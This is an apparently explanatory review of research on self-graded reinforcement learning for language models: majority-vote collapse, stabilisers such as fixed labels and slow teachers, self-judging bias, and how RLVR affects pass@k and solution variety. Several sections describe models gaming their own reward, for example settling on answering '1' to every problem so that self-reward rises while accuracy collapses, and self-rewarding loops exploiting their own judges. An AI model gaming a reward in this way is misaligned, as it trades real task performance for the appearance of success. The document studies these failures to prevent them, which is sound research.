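The expected reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always gives the same answer to a problem, right or wrong. A policy that answers 1 to every problem therefore earns the same reward as one that solves them all. A policy that gets each problem right 70% of the time earns 0.7, so switching to the constant answer would raise its reward by 0.3 while its accuracy fell almost to zero. The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this. At 0.001 per nat, a common setting, a gain of 0.3 offsets the penalty for 300 nats of divergence from the reference policy.

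Training may not reach every theoretical optimum, but this one is easy to learn. A single change to the shared weights, making "1" more likely at the end of an answer, can raise agreement on every problem at once, whereas learning to factorise polynomials helps with only some of them.

### Peak and collapse in a mathematics model

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested such a loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Each step took 16 problems, sampled 32 answers to each, and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. The researchers ran the loop on three training sets and compared it with the same algorithm trained on true answers. They measured single-attempt accuracy on unseen problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME.

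| Training set | Problems | Best result compared with training on true answers | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | About equal | Still level after ten passes |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12,000 | About equal | Collapse after more than two passes |
| DAPO (mostly harder competition problems) | 17,398 | About 75% of the final accuracy | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |

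At its peak, the loop roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three sets, and its early progress was hard to distinguish from that of training on true answers. On DAPO, the run trained on true answers kept improving slowly after the self-graded run began to decline. At 16 problems per step, the self-graded run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, well short of one pass through the set, so memorising repeated problems cannot explain the decline.

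In the DAPO run described earlier, the self-reward jumped while accuracy collapsed, and the KL divergence jumped at the same point. By step 1,200, the model's default answer was 1, even to a problem that asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is eight). Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without specialised mathematics training, also collapsed on DAPO, but it remained stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME set.

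The loop did not collapse when the researchers trained the model directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without giving it the answers. The model soon settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but these answers differed between problems, and accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that the small set prevented collapse. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so each has zero advantage and the problem stops affecting the weights. With only 30 problems, this soon happens to all of them. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the answers still differ, and the model can make them agree by giving the same stock answer to every problem.

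### One false majority, update by update

Even without a stock answer, the loop can lose a problem it used to solve. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the update for a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p and training fully optimises the vote reward with a KL penalty of β per nat, the new probability is

p_next = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

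Each update multiplies the majority answer's odds by exp(1/β) and lowers the probabilities of all the other answers by the same proportion. In the earlier example, the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With β = 2, the wrong answer's odds grow by a factor of 1.65 per update.

| Updates | Wrong majority answer (also the average reward) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
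| 0 | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 0.6% |

Real training takes only part of each such step, so the same path takes longer. The table also assumes that the wrong answer wins every vote, which He and colleagues' convergence theorem requires too. With 32 samples, the right answer would win the first vote about a third of the time. It would then lead by 52% to 36% and would probably win the next vote. If the wrong answer wins the first vote, it has about a 94% chance of winning the second. Chance in one early batch can therefore decide a close contest, and later votes rarely reverse the result.

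In this idealised loop, the lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their relative proportions. The policy settles on one final answer but may still reach it by a range of methods. If that answer is correct, the policy has lost nothing of value.

To check how often training changes whether an answer is right, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately. They used a related reward, the model's confidence in its own text. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer.

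### The same collapse elsewhere

He and colleagues also ran majority voting on DAPO with this smaller model. At first it matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then declined while the vote reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, across five kinds of self-generated reward. Training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

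Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, since a model can predict repeated text with confidence. Training deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, a measure that compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution.

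*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training collapsed with majority voting and with two confidence rewards, both on MATH and on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. As in the sucrose problem, one model correctly worked out the answer, 142, but then gave 0.

A run can also stall without collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by majority vote on the 2024 AIME problems. Agreement among the model's sampled answers rose much faster than it did under true labels and soon hit its ceiling. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22%, levelling off at around step 125. With the answers in agreement, the vote rewarded them all equally, so more training could not help.

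### Making the label harder to move

Several stabilisers weaken the link between the policy and its own labels. The bluntest fixes the labels in advance. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained against those stored answers. Training was much more stable than with votes retaken from the current policy, and reached about the same accuracy. The policy can no longer earn reward by giving the same answer to every problem, because it cannot change the labels to match. However, any wrong majority answer in the stored votes remains a label throughout training.

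Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse for three full passes. The researchers could identify these problems without an answer key, by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. Self-reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from switching to a stock answer. The researchers expect that longer training could still lead to collapse. A small labelled set can also show when to stop training. Stopping when accuracy peaked on 1% of the DAPO problems kept results on other tests close to their best.

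Zhang and colleagues tried two less drastic changes. In the first, another model paraphrases each problem, and the vote on one wording supplies the label for the other. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. The formula above suggests that it collapsed because a policy that outputs 1 for every problem also outputs 1 for every paraphrase, and so still earns full reward.

In the second version, a teacher supplies the votes. Its weights are a running average of the policy's past weights, and they move towards the current policy's weights by about 1% of the gap per step at first and 0.01% at the end. If the policy stopped changing, the teacher would close half the gap in about 70 steps early in training and about 7,000 steps late on. Giving a constant answer is still an optimum, but a policy that switched to one would lose reward for a long time before the teacher followed.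 This version remained stable on both training sets.

After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 50.0% on AMC with a plain majority vote, 51.7% with a frozen teacher, 54.4% with the slow teacher, and 61.8% with true labels. The slow teacher prevented collapse and closed about a third of the gap between majority voting and true labels.

All these methods still take the label from the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence. A second language model turns each answer's reasoning into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the output with the answer. If they match, the answer passes and counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose 30 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result and three of them pass, while 20 give the right result and ten pass. The wrong result wins a plain vote by 30 to 20 but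 loses the weighted vote by 42 to 60.

On the 2024 AIME, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 15.8% under plain voting to 20.8%. Liao and colleagues found that false majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and their largest gains came on the hardest problems. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52% to 49%, while voting with a logic solver's checks raised it to 79%.

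The checks can be wrong, because a language model writes the programs. Counting only the answers that passed worked less well than giving them extra weight, and a very weak checking model produced less stable labels than a plain vote did. Performance fell when the policy itself ran code while answering and the loop voted on the results. Liao and colleagues attribute this to coding mistakes entering the vote alongside reasoning mistakes.

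### Why wrong votes can still give the right update

Self-graded training kept pace with training on true labels for hundreds of steps, which is hard to explain from the single-problem analysis. On hard problem sets the majority answer is often wrong, and by that analysis every wrong majority should teach the model an error. More surprisingly, He and colleagues trained a model on individual problems where the best-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

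Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. Training adds up the updates from every problem in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. They found that, at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. The combined effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors point in the same direction.

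They split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. The first part changes only the size of the step. The second, which they call misdirection, changes where it leads. Let R be the length of the misdirected part relative to the true-label update, ε the share of problems with a wrong label, and B the number of problems in the batch. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

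Here s_e is the typical size of one problem's error, and s_g is the typical size of its true-label contribution. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the true-label contributions, respectively, line up across problems. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and the sum of the errors grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal grows in proportion to the batch size.

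Suppose half the labels are wrong, the two typical sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the useful part of the update keeps its full size, the majority-vote update deviates from the true-label one by these angles:

| Problems per batch | Unrelated errors | Errors aligned as closely as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
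| 4,096 | 4° | 27° |

A bigger batch removes the first kind of error but hardly touches the second.

Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors were of the first kind. They compared updates on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the true-label update, within the margin of error, on every model. The errors were no better aligned than those of a random reward. In one model's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority and some correct answers, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

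They then deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping 20% at random did not change the direction of the average update. Flipping 20% by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones reduced the update's cosine similarity with the true direction to 0.29. Both tests had the same error rate, so the difference came from the pattern of the errors. When the rule flipped 31% of labels, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

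This is strong evidence about single updates but weaker evidence about whole training runs. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems. The DAPO run in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* had barely reached its peak by then. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated somewhat faster than a random walk. By step 20, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true labels had raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap between the two methods at step 10.

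The two findings are compatible if the errors change during training. Early on, a model gets one problem wrong by dropping a minus sign and another by miscounting cases, and these errors mostly cancel. If the model later settles on a stock answer, every false label rewards the same behaviour and the errors reinforce each other. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by measuring how closely errors align in the steps just before a collapse. Batch size may also matter. For one of their models, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems per batch, and the run that collapsed on DAPO used 16.

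Their results also show a drawback of fixed labels. At step 20, they relabelled the policy's answers with votes from the original model. These labels were almost as accurate as the current ones, with the right majority on 33% of problems compared with 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98%. Fixed labels can still train a good model, as the DAPO experiment showed, but each step achieves less. Slower progress may be acceptable in a long training run, where collapse is the greater danger. The slow teacher is a compromise between fixed and current labels.

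### Models that judge their own prose

Essays and advice have no final answer to count, so in a self-graded loop the model has to judge them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely copied design. One model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each against written criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair for direct preference optimisation, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch. Over the first few rounds, the model improved at both writing and judging. Its responses also grew much longer, which could reflect better answers or a judge that scores longer responses higher.

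Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests that a judge's bias is more dangerous than a majority vote for a wrong answer. A judge that scores a confident tone too highly does so on every prompt, so its errors point the same way and a larger batch does not remove them. When they tested an off-the-shelf reward model on mathematics problems, its errors were far more aligned with one another than those of majority voting. Each update deviated only about 11 degrees from the true direction, but this kind of bias compounds over repeated updates. In Ferbach and colleagues' idealised loop, if a judge overrates confident answers by 0.1 on the reward scale, the ratio of confident answers to equally good cautious ones grows about 20-fold in 30 rounds.

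That calculation holds the bias fixed. In a self-judging loop, the same weights are used to write and judge answers, so training on confident answers may also change how the model scores them. The bias could grow or shrink, and the loop's own scores would not show which. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-rewarding loops exploit their own judges.

In a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, models revising by their own standards mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. They improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently, and moved the drafts towards their own habits of writing. The study did not retrain any model. If a loop trained on such revisions, each round would start from prose that already suited the judge, and selection would do less and less to correct the meaning.

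Self-judging can also make writing less varied without lowering its quality, because a judge that scores one response at a time cannot detect repetition across responses. The gold model in Raychev and colleagues' story experiment could not detect it either.

### Loops that write their own problems

Some loops also generate their own training problems. A proposer writes problems, and a solver answers each one several times and trains on the majority answer. The designs that He and colleagues describe differ in how they reward the proposer. R-Zero gives the highest reward for problems on which about half of the solver's answers agree, and penalises repetition. SQLM rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. SeRL gives the proposer no reward and instead filters its problems with simple rules.

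The aim is to keep the problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where it has most to learn. But a reward for difficulty doesn't depend on subject, so algebra and geometry problems that split the solver's votes evenly earn the proposer the same reward. The earlier results on equally rewarded outputs then apply to the proposer, so drift or feedback from gradient steps can leave it writing only one kind of problem. A penalty for repetition helps if it covers the same problem in different words, but it may miss many different problems that all depend on the same trick.

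Split votes are also an ambiguous sign. Agreement of 50% may mean that a problem is usefully hard, or that its wording allows two readings and the solver picks each one half the time. The proposer earns full reward in both cases. As the solver's answers become more consistent, the old problems stop earning reward and the proposer has to find new sources of disagreement, of which vague wording is one of the easiest.

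A proposer that aims for 50% agreement also steers the solver away from the problems on which its votes are most reliable. Liao and colleagues found more false majorities on harder problems, and training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists the collapse of the curriculum among the main risks of such systems, and argues that self-written tasks help only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant. Otherwise, the proposer, solver and scorer can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stays flat or falls.

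### How much better the model is at checking

All these loops depend on the model being better at picking out a good answer than at producing one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* defines this generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answer that a checking procedure selects from n samples, minus the accuracy of a single sample. Majority voting counts as a checking procedure. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, a vote over 32 samples finds the right one well over 90% of the time, and the gap is more than 50 percentage points. In the false-majority example, where one wrong answer has a probability of 45%, the same vote is right only about 38% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample. Taking more samples makes this kind of error more likely, and with 1,000 the vote is right only about 4% of the time.

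Majority-vote training depends on the vote being more accurate than a single sample, and it closes that gap as it proceeds. Once every sample gives the same answer, right or wrong, the vote is no more accurate than a single sample. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points but the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by only 2.6, so the gap shrank by about 21 points. Training with true labels shrank it by less, about 16 points, because the vote itself also improved by 9.9 points. The self-graded model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it could already find by voting.

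However, a model can become more accurate than its initial majority vote, because learning on one problem can help with another. Wilson and colleagues cite a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a vote accuracy of 66.4% on MATH-500. After training on the test problems without their answers, its single-sample accuracy was higher than that. In their own run, 66 of the 134 hardest problems in that set began with a wrong majority answer. By step 20, the majority answer was correct for 13 of these, although the model had not trained on them.

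Checking answers by other means can preserve the gap for longer. The coding model that checked answers for Liao and colleagues could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, yet its checks helped the policy, a different model, reach 20.8%. Running a program gave the checker information that the policy's votes did not contain, and the Python interpreter's output does not depend on whether the policy's answers agree. When the policy wrote the checking programs itself, it scored only 16.7%, which is within the noise of the 15.8% from plain voting. Two other models, however, gained more than three points by checking their own work. Rereading without any tool is weaker still. Chen and colleagues report that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse, though they do better when the task has explicit constraints to check.

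## Training with correct rewards: what happens to the range of solutions

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model given many attempts at each problem can solve fewer problems than it could before. Bad scoring is not the cause if the verifier is correct, because it rewards only right answers and rewards them all equally. A correct verifier also prevents reward from rising while accuracy falls, which can happen when a self-graded loop collapses. Chat models trained on human preferences also become less varied, but this may be because their reward models score one style higher than others.

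### Why accuracy can be the wrong target

RLVR maximises pass@1, or single-attempt accuracy. This suits someone who will read only one answer, but a user with a proof checker can let a model try hundreds of times and keep any proof that passes. If the aim is to solve as many problems as possible this way, pass@1 is only a proxy, and training can over-optimise it even though every reward is correct.

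Suppose a model solves an algebra problem on 50% of its attempts and a geometry problem on 2%. Training changes these rates to 95% and 0.05%.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.997 |
| After training | 95% | 0.05% | 0.475 | 0.56 |

With 256 attempts, the original model had a 99.4% chance of solving the geometry problem, but the trained model has a 12% chance. On average, the original model is ahead from four attempts per problem onward. More training on algebra could add almost nothing to pass@256, because 256 attempts with a 50% chance each were already almost certain to include a success. Raising the success rate per attempt on the geometry problem from 0.05% to 0.15% would increase the chance of solving it from 12% to 32%.

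RLVR typically samples eight or sixteen answers per problem. If a model solves a geometry problem 2% of the time, a group of eight answers will be all wrong 85% of the time. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so eight wrong answers produce no update. The algebra problem, which the model solves 50% of the time, produces an update almost every time. Both problems depend on the same weights, so the model's success rate on the geometry problem changes mainly as a side effect of training on other problems, which can lower it.

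### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern by comparing base models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They tested the models on six benchmarks, from school word problems to the AIME competition, with up to 1,024 answers per problem.

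The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with diagrams. The programming results are especially useful because a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

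They also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. For two AIME problems, they measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled answers the base model was already likely to write.

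Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning. In contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model did better than its base model at every k they tested.

Their own training runs suggest a more gradual process. The table shows test results for a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The tests used other Omni-MATH problems and MATH-500.

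| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose at first, but by only five problems, which could be chance. A developer who stopped at step 150 would have had most of the gain in pass@1 with little loss in pass@256.

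The claim that a base model sets a limit also depends on k. If the base model finds a solution once in a million attempts, 1,024 samples will almost certainly miss it, and a trained model that finds it regularly will seem to have learned something new. At the other extreme, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would solve every problem if k were astronomically large. Their result is about what these models can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

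### How much reward does lost entropy buy?

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, described the exchange between accuracy and variety with a fitted curve:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

In the equation R = −a·exp(H) + b, R is accuracy on test problems, H is the policy's average next-token entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy rises from 34% to 48% as entropy falls from 0.6 nats to 0.1, but only to 50% as entropy falls to zero. On this account, a run that loses its entropy early can gain little from further training.

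The entropy falls because training tends to reinforce what the model already does. For a small update, Cui and colleagues derived the approximation

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

where π is a token's probability and Δz is the change in its logit. If the tokens that were already likely get the largest increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked this formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models, and it correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the fall to tokens in answers that scored better than average. It also reports that the models whose entropy fell furthest were the most poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy.

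Drift would remove some entropy even if the rewards carried no information. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop that gives every sampled answer the same reward. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, its entropy is 0.611 nats. A random step of ten percentage points leads to either 80–20 or 60–40, with an average entropy of 0.587 nats. Huang and colleagues proved that expected entropy falls in this way whenever entropy is concave along the possible updates. In their experiments, it also fell when every answer received a reward of −1, although penalising the model's most frequent answers might seem to encourage variety.

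Entropy is a poor guide for comparing training methods. Yu, Li and Wu trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms. One of these, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero early in training, but the models it trained still solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500 problems with one attempt each. The algorithms that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate.

Restoring a trained model's entropy does not bring back the lost solutions either. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

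### Training on problems the model can already solve

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. They blamed the losses on overtraining, meaning continued training on problems that already contribute as much as they can to the measure of interest.

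A problem's pass@256 gets close to its maximum very early. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. More training can make the model solve the problem more reliably, but it cannot noticeably raise its pass@256. Even in the first epoch, or pass through the training set, most updates were on problems with at least one correct answer.

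The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, with eight answers per problem. These are the average results on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the first five epochs, pass@1 rose by almost eleven percentage points and pass@256 fell by 4.5. Over the next fifteen, pass@256 fell by another 4.6 points, while pass@1 rose by only 0.4. Success on the training problems kept rising during those fifteen epochs, from 69% to 77%. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems on at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start.

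They then restricted the updates to problems on which all eight answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates generally lowered it, and the drop grew with the success rate. In this version each wrong answer earns −1 and the rewards are not compared with a group average, so eight failures still produce an update. The update makes those wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for others, which may include a correct one.

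This experiment is good evidence that RLVR does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though it consists of single runs on one 7-billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model can easily fail all eight attempts in a group on a problem it sometimes solves. On the geometry problem above, this would happen 85% of the time. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from preserving rare successes.

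To look for new abilities directly, Yuan and colleagues tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks not used in training. The base model failed to solve 265 of these in 256 attempts each. After 20 epochs of ordinary RLVR, the model could solve 38 of those 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Chance accounts for some of these gains and losses. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has roughly even odds of being solved in 256 attempts, so it can appear to be gained or lost even when the model has not changed. Of the 38 problems gained, the trained model solved 21 only once and just three at least five times. Of the 152 problems lost, the base model had solved 32 at least five times. The evidence that the model lost problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gained any.

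Yuan and colleagues go too far in saying that updates on already solved problems cannot extend what a model can do. Such updates can do little to raise pass@256 on the same problem, but they may help with another. All 976 problems were outside the training set, so any real gains on them must have come from training on other problems. The diagnosis is still useful because it identifies where RLVR training yields little gain, and Yuan and colleagues used it to design a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating.

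### Reaching problems beyond the base model

If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has no successful solution to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplied solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem and chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it could not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions to these twenty problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

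Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems were unsolved in total after training, so the trained models must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

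The result shows that a trained model can reach well beyond its base model, and that twenty examples per round may be enough to start the process. It does not settle the dispute over RLVR, because the teacher's solutions contain information that a verifier does not provide. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model extends a model's range. The main comparison has no model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning added.

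The results for standard RLVR varied much more than its small average loss suggests. On MATH-500, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% but raised Qwen3-8B's from 91.7% to 96.4%. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B went from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly higher than with the curriculum. RLVR therefore does not always cause narrowing. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve.

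Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, changed how the model learns from its rewards. An evolution strategy makes several copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and scores each copy's answers. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Unlike GRPO, it never directly adjusts the probability of a particular answer.

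Three models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with the same amount of computation for each method, and then tested on six benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Base model | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pass@1 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| | Pass@32 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| | Pass@32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
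| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| | Pass@32 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

GRPO fell below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The evolution strategy had a higher average pass@32 than GRPO every time, but its pass@1 improved less and fell slightly with the largest model.

Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety among the copies. If two copies each solve a problem 10% of the time, one attempt from each gives at least one success 19% of the time. If one copy never solves it and the other solves it 20% of the time, the chance rises to 20%, although the average success rate is the same. The updated model keeps this advantage only under further conditions, which they state but do not show to hold in real training.

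A simpler explanation is that the evolution strategy kept more of the base model's range because it improved the model less. Its gains were small even though it moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. Comparing the two methods at equal pass@1 would help distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of training problems mattered too. The three models could already solve 70% to 92% of the GSM8K test problems at the first attempt. When Ba and colleagues trained another model on harder mathematics, GRPO raised its average pass@32 on competition problems from 77.4% to 78.0%. This fits the overtraining diagnosis, which attributes the harm to practising what the model can already do.

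### Which changes count as a loss of methods?

A model that loses one of its methods for solving a problem may still solve it by another, so pass@k detects the loss only when the model had no other method. Yu, Li and Wu therefore proposed a definition that counts methods directly. They say correct-solution mode collapse occurs when training concentrates a model's valid solutions on a substantially smaller effective number of distinct methods, suppressing some that it used to choose fairly often.

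They calculate the effective number of methods from the entropy of the choice of method, counting only solutions with a correct answer and valid reasoning:

N_eff = exp(H(method | correct and valid))

Suppose a model can solve a geometry problem by using similar triangles or by using coordinates. The table shows two ways training could raise its accuracy from 40% to 96%. In the entropy column, all wrong answers count as one outcome.

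| | Similar triangles | Coordinates | Wrong | Entropy (nats) | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Learning only | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Learning with mode collapse | 86.4% | 9.6% | 4% | 0.48 | 1.38 |

Entropy falls in both cases. Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones is learning, and it need not remove any method. In the last row, the model has also shifted heavily towards similar triangles. Pass@1 is 96% and pass@256 is practically 100% in both cases, so neither measure shows the difference. The definition also excludes cases where a model keeps its methods but starts writing each one more uniformly. Yu, Li and Wu call a collapse harmful only if it coincides with lower pass@k at large k or worse results on unfamiliar problems.

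In their experiments, incorrect answers nearly always had higher token entropy than correct ones, even on the same problems. A model will therefore tend to lose entropy simply by making fewer mistakes.

All the trained models whose methods could be assessed had lost some variety, as the replicator analysis of GRPO would predict. The 3-billion-parameter models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their effective number of methods, depending on the algorithm, and the 7-billion-parameter models kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. If a model starts with two equally common methods, keeping 90% means moving to a split of about 73 to 27. These modest losses came from a single pass through 8,000 problems.

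Models that kept more solution methods also tended to have a higher pass@64, but this comparison included only five or six models of each size. The study used one model family and one run per setting, and relied on a language model to judge whether the reasoning was valid. It supports a useful distinction, but gives weaker evidence of how much variety RLVR usually removes.

### When accuracy collapses as well

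Losing solution methods may eventually reduce a model's accuracy as well as its range. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports training runs in which accuracy rose for a time and then dropped abruptly. This happened in models from the Qwen and Phi families and with five training recipes, including two that penalised movement away from the reference model.

The study treats two solutions as the same strategy if reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, and if reinforcing other solutions affects both similarly. On MATH-500, pairs of solutions that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly linked in this way than pairs that used different methods, so the definition roughly matches what a mathematician would call a method.

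The proposed explanation combines the tendency for one strategy to dominate, described earlier, with a theorem about accuracy. The theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy P on N problems, which grows in proportion to

m·N^(P−γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies the model initially had for any problem, and γ is a small allowance for answers that also fit other problems. With N = 500, m = 4 and γ = 0, the expression equals about 577 at 80% accuracy and 48 at 40%. As training removes strategies, the model eventually has too few to sustain its accuracy. The argument does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where many problems share the same few answers.

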